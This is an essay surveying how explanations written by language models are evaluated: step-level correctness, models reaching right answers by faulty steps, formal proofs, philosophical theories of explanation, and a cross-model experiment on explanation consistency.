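A grader can avoid dependence on a single model answer by checking each step on its own merits. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the many ways of doing this and sorted what they measure into four criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the step is true to the question and any documents supplied with it.
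- **Validity:** the step contains no error, for instance because it follows from earlier steps or calculates correctly.
- **Coherence:** earlier steps have supplied what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing has said where the 42 came from.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the right answer.

The false sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965" can fail in different ways. It is ungrounded if the year in the question is 1955, and invalid if, according to earlier steps, he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

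Correctness covers groundedness and validity. Utility is a poor substitute because a false step can still lead to the right answer. For example, the false claim that weight always cancels has high utility for a patient who weighs 72 kg, because weight does cancel in that case. Utility is easy to measure, though, since a program can estimate it from how often a step leads to the right answer, without anyone reading the step.

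*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks medical reasoning step by step and counts a step as wrong if it makes any factual claim that is incorrect or lacks support in established knowledge. In its example, a model has to say what blood flow in the leg veins looks like on an ultrasound scan, and the right answer is "monophasic". The first four steps are acceptable. In the fifth, the model says that the flow is triphasic, which is typical of arteries. In the sixth, it explains the triphasic pattern by valves that open and close in sequence, a mechanism that doesn't exist. In the seventh, it picks the option that matches the pattern "observed" in the veins. The seventh step counts as an error because it repeats the false claim. It would have passed if it had only drawn a valid inference from that claim. For a learner, the sixth step may do the most harm,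 since an invented mechanism makes the false claim easier to believe and remember.

Between 22% and 36% of steps in the datasets contained an error. Small models wrote the steps, and the highest error rate came from questions that the model often got wrong. A GPT model labelled the steps, and two graduate students corrected its labels against medical references.

An argument can also fail even when every step is correct. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) point out that anyone who proposes a diagnosis must look for the key evidence, rule out alternatives and deal with findings that don't fit. Suppose an explanation supports a diagnosis of pneumonia by citing a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, without considering tuberculosis. Each statement may be true, but they don't establish the diagnosis. Cao and Chen therefore compare the whole argument with a profile of the disease drawn from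 clinical guidelines.

### Right answers with faulty steps

Yeadon and colleagues measured how often current models reach a right answer through a false step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The researchers looked for the first step in each solution that committed to a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

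That figure is approximate because experts find it hard to agree on such errors. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately labelled all of them by debating each other. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both sets marked a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, and his rulings decided 16 of the 24 cases.

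Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, print a full example of a right answer with bad reasoning, from a much smaller model. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every n

fᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾⁺¹(n) + gᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾(n) = f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1

A superscript here means repeated application, so f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n with g(n) = 1.

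The model tried two other pairs and found that both fail at n = 1. It then proposed the right pair without deriving it, confirmed that it works at n = 1 (1 + 1 = 2 − 1 + 1) and called it a solution. The pair is a solution, because both sides equal n + 1 for every n, but the model never showed this. To prove that no other solution exists, it assumed that g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n+1), and substituted f(n) = n. It misread f²(n) as the square of n and got n² + 1 = n + 1. It noted that this isn't true for all n and concluded that f(n) = n is the only solution.

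That last step, taken literally, contradicts the model's answer. Without the misreading, the equation becomes n + 1 = n + 1, which confirms the answer but doesn't rule out others. Someone who grades only the answer will give full marks, but a student who studies the solution may conclude that one case proves a general rule, and won't have learned how to solve the problem.

Some faults are less damaging. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step that departed from the supplied text still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had used knowledge from its training that happened to be correct, and sometimes it corrected the error. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that final answers seldom depended on the erroneous steps. Those steps went unused because the model switched strategy (40.0%) or detected the mistake (33.3%), among other reasons. A learner may even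 benefit from seeing a mistake and its correction, but a mistake left uncorrected still teaches something false, whether or not the answer depended on it.

Other studies report higher rates but count different things. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found that 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited to various frontier models came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure because the model bypassed the number theory that the question was meant to test. The solution is still correct, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product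 must be the answer. These rates are better evidence of whether models have a particular skill than of whether their explanations are true.

### Proofs that a machine accepts

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a proof. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results already proved. Language models are less strict as graders. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, the consensus grade from human experts was 67.7%, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 90.2%.

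Writing a formal proof of a whole argument is much harder than proving one step of it. *ProofGap* (2026) gave five general-purpose models eight attempts at single steps taken from written solutions, and eight at the full exercises. The models proved between 72.5% and 92.5% of the steps about definite and indefinite integrals. The best models proved 2.5% of the full exercises, and the others proved none.

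Specialised efforts may now do far better. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Where a Lean proof exists, mathematicians can be very confident that the formal statement is true, but they still have to check that it means what the manuscript claims. Lean also checks only the formal text, so the prose beside it could misdescribe the argument. A reader could also work through both without seeing why the theorem holds.

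Philosophers of mathematics have long argued about what such a reader is missing. Take the theorem that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction checks that the formula holds for n = 1, then shows that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

In another proof, we write the sum 1 + 2 + … + n forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row makes n(n + 1)/2. Lean would accept either proof, but most people feel that the second one shows why the formula is true.

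Mark Steiner, in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), proposed that an explanatory proof shows how the result depends on a characteristic property of the objects, so that a reader can see what would happen if the property changed. The column proof depends on the even spacing of the numbers, so it also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15: four columns of 18 make 72, and half of that is 36. Marc Lange argued in *Why Proofs by Mathematical Induction Are Generally Not Explanatory* (2009) that induction can't explain because it can start anywhere. A proof that starts at n = 5 and works both up and down is as good as one that starts at n = 1. If the usual proof made the first case part of the reason for the fifth, the proof from n = 5 would make the fifth part of the reason for the first, which is circular.

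In *Explanation, Independence and Realism in Mathematics* (1987), Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, apart from the questions someone brings to it. If they are right, the induction proof falls short only by its readers' own standard. Either way, a proof can pass the strictest available test of correctness without helping a student understand why the theorem is true.

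Correctness still has to come first, as Petrov and colleagues' results show. They had models prove the answers to 382 competition problems and compared how concise, how light on calculation and how easy to follow the proofs were. They compared two models only where both had produced a correct and complete proof. A model's accuracy correlated only weakly with these qualities, at between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote 3.5 times as much as its arguments needed. When the researchers included incorrect proofs, the five most accurate models did worse in 18 of 20 ratings, because weaker models gained from wrong arguments that were simple and high-level.

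### Falsehoods that teach

Teachers regularly say false things, often with good results. Physics courses explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract one another, although real molecules have volume and do attract. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such claims felicitous falsehoods and denies that they are just a stage on the way to a true account. She argues that a falsehood can give understanding if it highlights a feature of the real thing, as the model gas highlights the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), she considers a child who learns that humans descended from apes. She says this is strictly false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not itself an ape, but the child still understands more about human origins than before.

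Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). LIME and similar post-hoc methods explain an AI system by fitting a simple model to its behaviour. Critics object that the simple model works in a completely different way from the original system, so it offers a rationalisation and not an explanation. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets, and scientists learn from them anyway. He is discussing claims about an AI system, which fall under faithfulness, but the reasoning is the same as for gases.

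Defenders of truth answer that a simplification works only if it is true in the respects that matter. Strevens thinks the false parts of an idealised model mark what makes no difference. On his reading, treating molecules as points indicates that their size doesn't affect the relation between pressure and volume, which is close to true for a thin gas. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue in *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019) that the falsehoods are only convenient and contribute nothing to understanding.

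The reply is convincing for most teaching examples, and it explains why some simplifications fail. "Weight always cancels" is simpler than the real formula, but it is false about something that changes the dose. Treating molecules as points also fails when the gas is close to turning liquid, because attraction then strongly affects the pressure. Elgin would probably agree about both cases, since "true enough" means true enough for some purpose. The remaining dispute is whether the false part itself helps the reader learn.

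It is more useful for a grader to know whether the writer simplified knowingly. Ren and colleagues accept an approximation if the solution states and justifies it and the task allows it, but not if the solution silently drops a condition and solves an easier problem. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that assumes a triangle is equilateral and gets the right maximum area, because the largest triangle happens to be equilateral. The assumption would have been legitimate if the solution had proved that fact, but it didn't, so the model was right by luck.

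Step-level checks don't yet handle simplifications well. Zhao and colleagues count a step as an error if it contains any incorrect claim, so a strict grader would fail a good lesson on gases for saying that molecules are points. To pass it, the grader would need to take into account that the lesson is for beginners, who won't use it to design a tank for liquefied gas.

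## The case for judging an explanation by its reader

Whether a simplified lesson on gases is good enough depends on who will use it. Some philosophers go further and hold that no explanation can be judged without saying who it is for. They see explaining as an act of communication whose quality depends on what the reader already knows and wants to know. The patient who didn't know the units got a true and faithful explanation, but it was a poor one for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* associates this approach with ordinary language philosophy, which starts from how people actually explain things.

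### Why-questions and their contrasts

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "why the apple and not the pear?", and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. It may also mean "why did he eat it when he could have refused?", and the answer must give his motives.

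Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor has warped. The topic of her question is the fact that it warped. The contrast class contains the alternatives she has in mind, perhaps that this conductor kept its shape, or that a different one warped. The relevance relation is the kind of reason she wants, such as the events that led up to the warping, the magnetic field that made it possible, or the function the bend serves. Someone who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, that its alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A is the kind of reason she asked for.

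Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is given accepted science, how far it favours the fact to be explained over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. He gives no formula for combining these grades and doubts that one would be worth having. An answer can favour a fact even while making it less probable. In one of his examples, a fact and its nine alternatives each start with a probability of 9.9%. The answer lowers the fact's probability to 9% but lowers the alternatives' to almost nothing, so the fact is now much more probable than any of them.

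Van Fraassen also answers the flagpole problem with a story. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace. His host explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower, which he says he chose to honour Marie Antoinette. A housemaid tells the guest that the host really built the tower on the spot where he had killed a woman he loved, and made it high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the tower. Van Fraassen infers that whether the tower explains the shadow or the shadow explains the tower depends on context.

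The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports a convincing answer from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon. The host's desire for a long shadow explains the tower's height, but the shadow itself doesn't, because he would have built the same tower even if clouds had covered the sun ever since.

Kitcher and Salmon also object that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules this relation out. But that reply does little to help in cases where scientists agree that a theory is true and disagree about whether it explains something.

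### Intentions and surprise

Peter Achinstein thought van Fraassen's theory depended too little on people. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984), he argued that it isn't genuinely pragmatic, despite van Fraassen's claim that it is. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), reads the theory similarly. On this reading, the audience influences which type of relation counts as explanatory, but the theory is still mainly about relations in the world.

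In *The Nature of Explanation* (1986), Achinstein treats an explanation as the product of an act in which a speaker intends to make something understandable. The same sentence, "The ice is thin," can be a warning or an explanation of why someone fell in. For Achinstein, whether an explanation is good depends on both the explainer and the audience.

Peter Gärdenfors focused on what the audience believes. In *A pragmatic approach to explanations* (1980), he argued that statements explain a fact only relative to a "knowledge situation", and that they must raise the fact's "belief value" in a non-trivial way. The belief value is roughly how probable the fact would have seemed to someone who hadn't yet learned it. For example, a wet street on a sunny day surprises a passer-by until they learn that a cleaning truck has just gone past.

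Reducing surprise isn't enough, as an example from Salmon shows. A man named John Jones takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Salmon aimed the example at Hempel and Oppenheim. If it is a law that men who take the pills regularly don't become pregnant, then the law and Jones's habit together entail the outcome, yet most people deny that the pills explain it. The example also works against Gärdenfors. A listener who knows that the pills prevent pregnancy, but not that men can't become pregnant, might give Jones an 80% chance of avoiding pregnancy this year and raise it to 99% when he hears about the pills. The news makes the outcome less surprising to him, even though the pills had nothing to do with it.

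### Whether the audience changes what explains

In *Depth*, Strevens holds that a set of causal facts explains a phenomenon, and that the texts people call explanations are attempts to convey some of those facts. He compares the study of communication to an astronomer's study of the atmosphere, which is useful only because it helps the astronomer see the stars more clearly.

There are good reasons to think that what explains an event doesn't depend on an audience. An asteroid impact explained the extinction of the dinosaurs for millions of years before anyone could ask about it. Two readers can need different texts about the same event without disagreeing about what caused it. David Lewis called the whole truth about an event's causal history "the explanation", so different texts can give their readers different parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hempel and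 Salmon also accepted that a text can enlighten one reader and baffle another. To refute them, a critic has to show that a theory that leaves out the audience gets explanation itself wrong.

Potochnik tries to show this with vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for others in their group that haven't fed. Suppose two teams of biologists both ask why bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One team studies natural selection and needs to hear that a bat that fails to feed is at high risk of starving, so bats that share, and later receive food in return, do better than bats that don't. The other team studies how traits spread and needs to hear whether bats inherit the habit through genes or learn it from the adults that raise them. The facts, the question and the contrast are the same for both teams, but Potochnik holds that the answer one team needs is a "non-explanation" for the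 other. She concludes that the audience's interests come first, because they determine which facts explain.

Potochnik argues that giving both teams both answers would mislead them as well as waste their time. An account of selection that included the details of inheritance would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on those details, which it doesn't. This is the weakest step in her argument. If everything in the longer account is true, a reader who reaches that conclusion has made a false inference from true statements, and Strevens can call that a failure of communication.

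The dispute matters less to someone grading a text. Potochnik agrees with Strevens that an explanation must report what the phenomenon depends on. No text could contain all of what Lewis calls "the explanation", so every writer has to choose what to include. That choice can serve a reader well or badly even if the facts are the same for everyone.

### How a reply changes the listener's beliefs

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give a formal theory of that selection. They agree with the philosophers who look for explanation in the world that the underlying relation is fixed, and they take it to be causation, but they select which causes to mention according to the audience's needs. Van Fraassen discussed a road death that a physician would attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to negligent driving, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake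 and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. He took such cases to show that explanation has no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people cite parts of the same causal history and differ because their listeners have different decisions to make.

In their first example, adapted from Gärdenfors, Alice has just returned from a work trip. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she says, "I was just in Rome!"

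Bob's knowledge takes the form of a causal model, a list of variables with rules for how some depend on others. In this model, Alice has a tan if she was in Rome and Rome was sunny, or if she went to a tanning salon. Five situations are consistent with her tan:

| Alice in Rome? | Sun in Rome? | Tanning salon? | Is "because I was in Rome" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
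| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows from how Harding and colleagues define "because". "F because X" is true in a situation if X is an actual cause of F there. The usual test is whether F would not have happened without X. That test fails if Alice got sun in Rome and also went to the salon, because either would have been enough to tan her. Harding and colleagues count both as causes in that case. But if it rained in Rome, the trip there can't have caused the tan.

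Bob starts with a prior, which gives each situation a probability. Suppose that all five are equally likely. The simplest kind of listener, the "literal listener", discards every situation in which the message is false and rescales the rest. For a situation s and a message m:

P₀(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) if m is true in s, and 0 if m is false in s

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Alice's reply leaves two possible situations, each with probability 1/2. The probability that Rome was sunny rises from 3/5 to 1, although Alice never mentioned the weather. The probability that she went to a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2. If Bob had already known that it rained in Rome all week, her reply would have fitted none of the situations he thought possible.

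### From beliefs to a score

To score the reply, the theory also needs a decision problem, which consists of the actions open to the listener and a reward R(a, s) for taking action a in situation s. Harding and colleagues don't give Bob one in this example, so suppose he wants sun and can either fly to Rome or stay at home, and that the weather in Rome won't change. Flying is worth 1 if Rome is sunny and −2 if it isn't, and staying is worth 0. Before Alice replies, flying has an expected reward of (3/5 × 1) + (2/5 × −2) = −1/5, so Bob would stay. After her reply, the literal listener is certain that Rome is sunny, so he flies.

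The theory allows for listeners who don't always choose the best action:

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σ P₀(s | m) R(a, s))

The sum over situations gives the expected reward. The larger β is, the more reliably the listener picks the action with the highest expected reward. Harding and colleagues mostly let β go to infinity, so the listener always picks that action, as Bob does here.

The speaker anticipates this choice. In situation s, the utility to her of saying m is the reward that the literal listener would then get, and she also takes into account the cost of producing and understanding the message:

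U(m, s) = Σ π₀(a | m) R(a, s)

S(m | s) ∝ exp(β′ × [U(m, s) − Cost(m)])

Here the sum runs over actions, and β′ measures how reliably she picks the best message. Suppose Alice can mention either Rome or the salon, the two messages have equal cost, and she always picks the better one. If she mentions the salon, the literal listener considers only the four situations in which she went there. Rome is sunny in half of them, so flying has an expected reward of (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × −2) = −1/2, and he stays at home. Alice therefore does best to mention Rome if Rome is sunny and the salon if it isn't.

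The "pragmatic listener" works backwards from the speaker's choice. He asks in which situations she would have said what she said:

P₁(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × S(m | s)

When this listener hears "I was in Rome", he infers that Rome is sunny, and he flies too. The goodness of the explanation is what he gains from it in the actual situation, with π₁ for his choice after the message and π for the choice he would have made without it:

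Goodness(m, s) = Σ π₁(a | m) R(a, s) − Σ π(a) R(a, s)

If Alice got her tan from the Roman sun, Bob flies and receives 1. Without her reply, he would have stayed and received 0, so the reply scores 1 − 0 = 1. If he had already intended to fly, the same reply would have scored 0. A negative score means that saying nothing would have been better.

### Why some causes are better to mention

Two messages can be equally informative but not equally useful. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He doesn't know whether such fires need thatch, drought, both, or either one. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of these four possibilities. But the reply about thatch rules out the only one in which his roof is safe, so it helps him more in deciding whether to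 replace the roof.

Often a speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a game in which he changes one factor and wins if the change would make the difference between a fire and no fire. His score is averaged over the circumstances that might have held. Suppose that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought half the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only in a drought (50% of cases) and changing the drought makes a difference only to a thatched house (10%), so the speaker should mention the roof. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (50%) and changing the drought makes a difference only to a house without thatch (90%), so she should mention the drought.

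People make similar choices in experiments. They tend to cite the more unusual of two causes when the outcome needs both, and the more usual one when either would be enough. This is some evidence that the theory describes how people explain, but weaker evidence that it sets a good standard for explanations, since people may habitually choose explanations that don't serve their listeners well.

The pragmatic listener can also learn from being told a cause he already knew about. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She replies, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, but he can infer that the birthday isn't to blame, because Alice would have mentioned it, so he now knows what to apologise for. A rule that explanations must cite something unknown would wrongly exclude her reply.

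The cost term covers differences in wording. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may report the same cause, but most listeners need more effort to work out the second. The second may be easier for someone who knows what that event was but has never heard the term "short circuit". The patient whose lab report used different units had the same kind of problem.

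### False explanations that help

When Bob is deciding whether to fly to Rome, Alice does best to mention Rome if it is sunny there, even if she stayed home and got her tan at the salon. "Because I was in Rome" is then false, but Bob flies, enjoys the sun and receives 1, so the explanation scores 1. The truth about the salon would have scored 0 because Bob would have stayed home. The pragmatic listener knows that Alice chooses her reply this way, so hearing it raises his probability that she went to Rome only from 3/5 to 2/3.

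The formula can therefore reward a false explanation. Harding and colleagues say that causation contributes to goodness "only instrumentally", through the success it brings the listener, and truth isn't among the five virtues they derive from their theory. Their speaker also considers only usefulness and cost. But they describe explanations as messages that give causal information, and one could argue that a false "because" gives none and so isn't an explanation, however well it scores. Building this into the theory would require limiting the speaker to true messages. Bob could then be certain, as the literal listener was, that Alice had been in Rome.

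Another defence is that most listeners have more than one decision to make. Suppose Bob is also wondering whether to ask Alice to recommend a tanning salon. Asking is worth 2 if she has been to one and −4 if she hasn't, because the question would offend her. His total reward is the sum of the rewards for both decisions. Without an explanation, he would stay at home and ask, since asking has an expected reward of (4/5 × 2) + (1/5 × −4) = 4/5. Alice's best policy is now to mention the salon whenever she has been there, so Bob takes "I was in Rome" to mean that she hasn't. If she says it falsely, he flies to a sunny Rome and doesn't ask, for a total of 1. With no explanation he would have received 0 + 2 = 2, so the falsehood's score is 1 − 2 = −1.

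This defence helps only when the other decisions matter enough. In Salmon's example, "because he takes the pills" would mislead a listener deciding whether Jones should keep paying for them, but would do no harm to one who only had to predict whether Jones would be pregnant next year. The statement fails for both listeners because the pills aren't a cause, but that counts against it only if explanations have to be true. It seems better to require truth separately than to hope that usefulness will ensure it, especially when the writer doesn't know what readers will do with the text. Harding and colleagues adapt their model of the speaker from Sumers and colleagues (2023), who treat truthfulness and relevance as separate kinds of utility. The goodness formula could do the same.

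### The speaker's intention and the listener's benefit

For Achinstein, an explainer must intend to make something understandable, but the goodness formula has no term for the speaker's intention. This difference rarely shows in the examples because Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows the actual situation and wants only to help. They note that later work could drop both assumptions.

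Suppose Alice earns a commission on flights. It rained throughout her stay in Rome, and she got her tan at a salon. She tells Bob that the tan came from Rome, so he books a flight and spends a wet weekend there. He reaches the conclusion she intended, but the explanation scores −2 − 0 = −2. An honest explainer can cause the same kind of harm by mistake. For example, the clear calculation with the wrong age would do this if a reader used its result to choose a dose.

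An explanation can help a reader even when it doesn't lead them to the author's intended conclusion. The model's explanation failed to communicate its conclusion to a reader who could correct the misread age from the patient note, but it still helped that reader find the right answer.

Generalisation to new readers is easier to measure than benefit to them, because an experimenter can compare the reader's conclusion with the one the author intended without knowing the right answer or what the reader wants. Measuring benefit requires knowing both, and the result may change for a reader with different plans. But a high rate of agreement with the author benefits readers only if the author's conclusion is right, which someone has to check separately.

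## An experiment: does one model's explanation lead other models to the same answer?

Agreement is easiest to count when the readers are language models, because researchers can give the same text to as many of them as they like. Pal and colleagues ran such an experiment in January 2026. They hold that a good explanation guides a new user as the explainer intended, and they write on their project page that it should be "learnable" as well as correct.

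The motivation is partly scientific. A model may one day solve a problem that no person has solved, and scientists can learn from its reasoning only if that reasoning describes the problem rather than the model's own quirks. If other models can't use the reasoning, it may be full of such quirks.

### How the experiment works

Pal and colleagues used five models with public weights: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B ("Nemotron" below), OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model normally writes its reasoning between two markers and then answers. The researchers controlled what stood between the markers, in four conditions:

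- No reasoning. The space was empty.
- The model's own reasoning. The model either chose the most probable next word every time (greedy decoding) or drew at random from the more probable ones (sampling).
- Another model's reasoning, in place of its own.
- Reasoning assembled from several models. Two models proposed candidates for the next sentence, each at most 15 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Another model picked the candidate that it found least surprising, and the process repeated until the reasoning ended or reached a length limit.

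The selection in the last condition favours sentences that the selecting model treats as natural continuations of the problem and the text so far. This may filter out one model's oddities, but it doesn't check whether the sentences are true.

The problems came from two benchmarks. The researchers drew 100 examples at random from MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical calculations that includes Cockcroft-Gault. The other benchmark was Instruction Induction, in which a model sees five inputs with their outputs and has to write the instruction that connects them. For instance, if "fig, apple, banana" gives 3 and "plum, kiwi, orange" gives 4, the instruction might be to find the shortest item and count its letters. The researchers took eight of this benchmark's tasks, wrote 12 harder ones, and used five examples of each.

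A reader that finds "the answer is 80" in an explanation doesn't need the reasoning, so that sentence alone could get every reader to give the same answer. Pal and colleagues therefore had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete any statement of the answer and leave the other sentences unchanged. The accuracy figures below are for explanations without stated answers, unless noted otherwise.

### Agreement with each other and agreement with the author

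The main measure is consistency, which is how often different models give the same answer when shown the same explanation. For a single problem with a single answer, it comes to

consistency = pairs of readers who give the same answer / all pairs of readers

Suppose five readers receive an explanation of the kidney calculation and answer 80, 80, 80, 80 and 75. Five readers form (5 × 4) / 2 = 10 pairs. The four who answered 80 form (4 × 3) / 2 = 6 pairs, and no other pair agrees, so 6 of the 10 pairs agree and consistency is 60%.

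This calculation leaves out the author's own answer, so consistency is 60% whether or not most readers reached the intended conclusion. If the author meant 80, four of the five readers reached it. If the author had misread the man's age as 65 and meant 75, only one did. The second case could easily arise in this experiment, because every reader also had the patient note and could correct the age.

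The paper describes the measure in two ways. In the caption to its first figure, the measure is agreement between the model that wrote the explanation and the model that gives the final answer. In the formula, it is agreement between any two models in the group that read the same text. When all five models read one model's reasoning, the model that wrote it is among the five and appears in four of the ten pairs, so the average only partly reflects that model's conclusion.

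In an appendix, Pal and colleagues separate the pairs that include the author from those that don't, and the pairs with the author agree more often. This is decent evidence that readers were moving towards the author's conclusion and not merely towards one another. If the author were the reader who answered 75, for example, none of its four pairs would agree, while all six of the others would. Comparing each reader's answer with the one that o4-mini deleted would have been more direct, because the author's answer in these pairs is the one it gave after reading its own text with the answer removed, which may differ from its original answer.

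Reaching the author's answer to one problem is also easier than predicting what the author would do on a different one. For prediction, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more informative than explanations that other models wrote about it.

### More agreement, much of it on wrong answers

On the medical calculations, consistency between models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when they shared an explanation. By comparison, when one model reasoned through a problem twice, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling, its two answers matched only 20% to about 50% of the time, depending on the model. Different models sharing an explanation could therefore agree more often than a single model did when it reasoned through the problem twice.

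The results on Instruction Induction are weaker evidence than the medical results. Consistency rose from 54% to 62% with the assembled reasoning, but these figures measure similarity, not the percentage of pairs that agreed. Two instructions can mean the same thing in different words, so Pal and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are. "Count the letters in the shortest item" and "count the letters in the longest item" would probably get a high score despite meaning opposite things. Accuracy, scored in the same way, barely changed, with averages between 0.55 and 0.61 in every condition.

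Agreement on wrong answers rose too. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations steer readers, since a model that ignored the text would be unlikely to make the author's particular mistake. The accuracy figures put a lower limit on this kind of agreement. Two readers can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is, so the share of pairs that agree on the right answer can't exceed the readers' average accuracy. That average never went above 42% on the medical calculations, even with the stated answers left in. When consistency was 66%, at least 24 points of it, more than a third, must have been agreement on wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been close to correct, because Pal and colleagues required an exact match instead of applying the benchmark's 5% margin for laboratory formulas.

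The table gives the percentage of medical calculations that each model got right with different reasoning in front of it.

| Reader | No reasoning | Its own (greedy) | Nemotron's | GPT-OSS-20B's | QwQ-32B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 10 | 14 | 14 | 26 | 34 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 24 | 15 | 44 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 | 24 | 43 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 38 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38 | 41 | 34 | 44 | 37 |

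With only 100 problems, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the larger differences are hard to dismiss. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right with no reasoning but 24% with the reasoning of Nemotron, the weakest model. OpenThinker-7B improved from 18% with no reasoning to 44% with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, which is about as well as GPT-OSS-20B did itself.

An explanation that lowers a reader's accuracy from 45% to 24% may still succeed by the standard of generalisation. Nemotron's own answers were right only 14% of the time, so a reader who followed its reasoning faithfully would have got most problems wrong.

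Khandekar and colleagues later released a version of MedCalc-Bench with corrected reference answers. Pal and colleagues repeated the analysis on the problems that appear in both versions and found the same trends in consistency. This suggests that the trends don't depend on the choice of problems. Correcting the reference answers wouldn't change consistency much, since it compares readers only with each other.

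### What people made of the explanations

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate explanations of medical calculations. The explanations covered 10 problems and came from four sources: GPT-OSS-20B, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and two combinations assembled sentence by sentence. Each participant saw five problems and rated, from 1 to 5, how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they felt they had understood. They also ranked the explanations from most to least understandable.

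People gave higher ratings to the sources whose explanations produced more consistency among models. Accuracy was less closely related to the ratings. People rated explanations highest when QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B proposed the sentences and GPT-OSS-20B chose among them. GPT-OSS-20B's own explanations came last, scoring 1.58 points lower on clarity than those.

Pal and colleagues advise caution because there were only four sources. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so two rankings will quite often look similar by chance. The statistics are also less settled than the paper's main text suggests. In the main text, the gap in clarity between GPT-OSS-20B and the less popular combination is not significant, but an appendix table that uses a different test marks the same 0.31-point gap as highly significant. That table reports 375 pairs of ratings for every comparison, but 15 people who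 each saw five problems would give 75. Pairing each of a person's five ratings of one source with all five of their ratings of another would give 375. If that is what happened, the test used every rating five times and made the differences look more certain than they are. The larger gaps are significant in both analyses.

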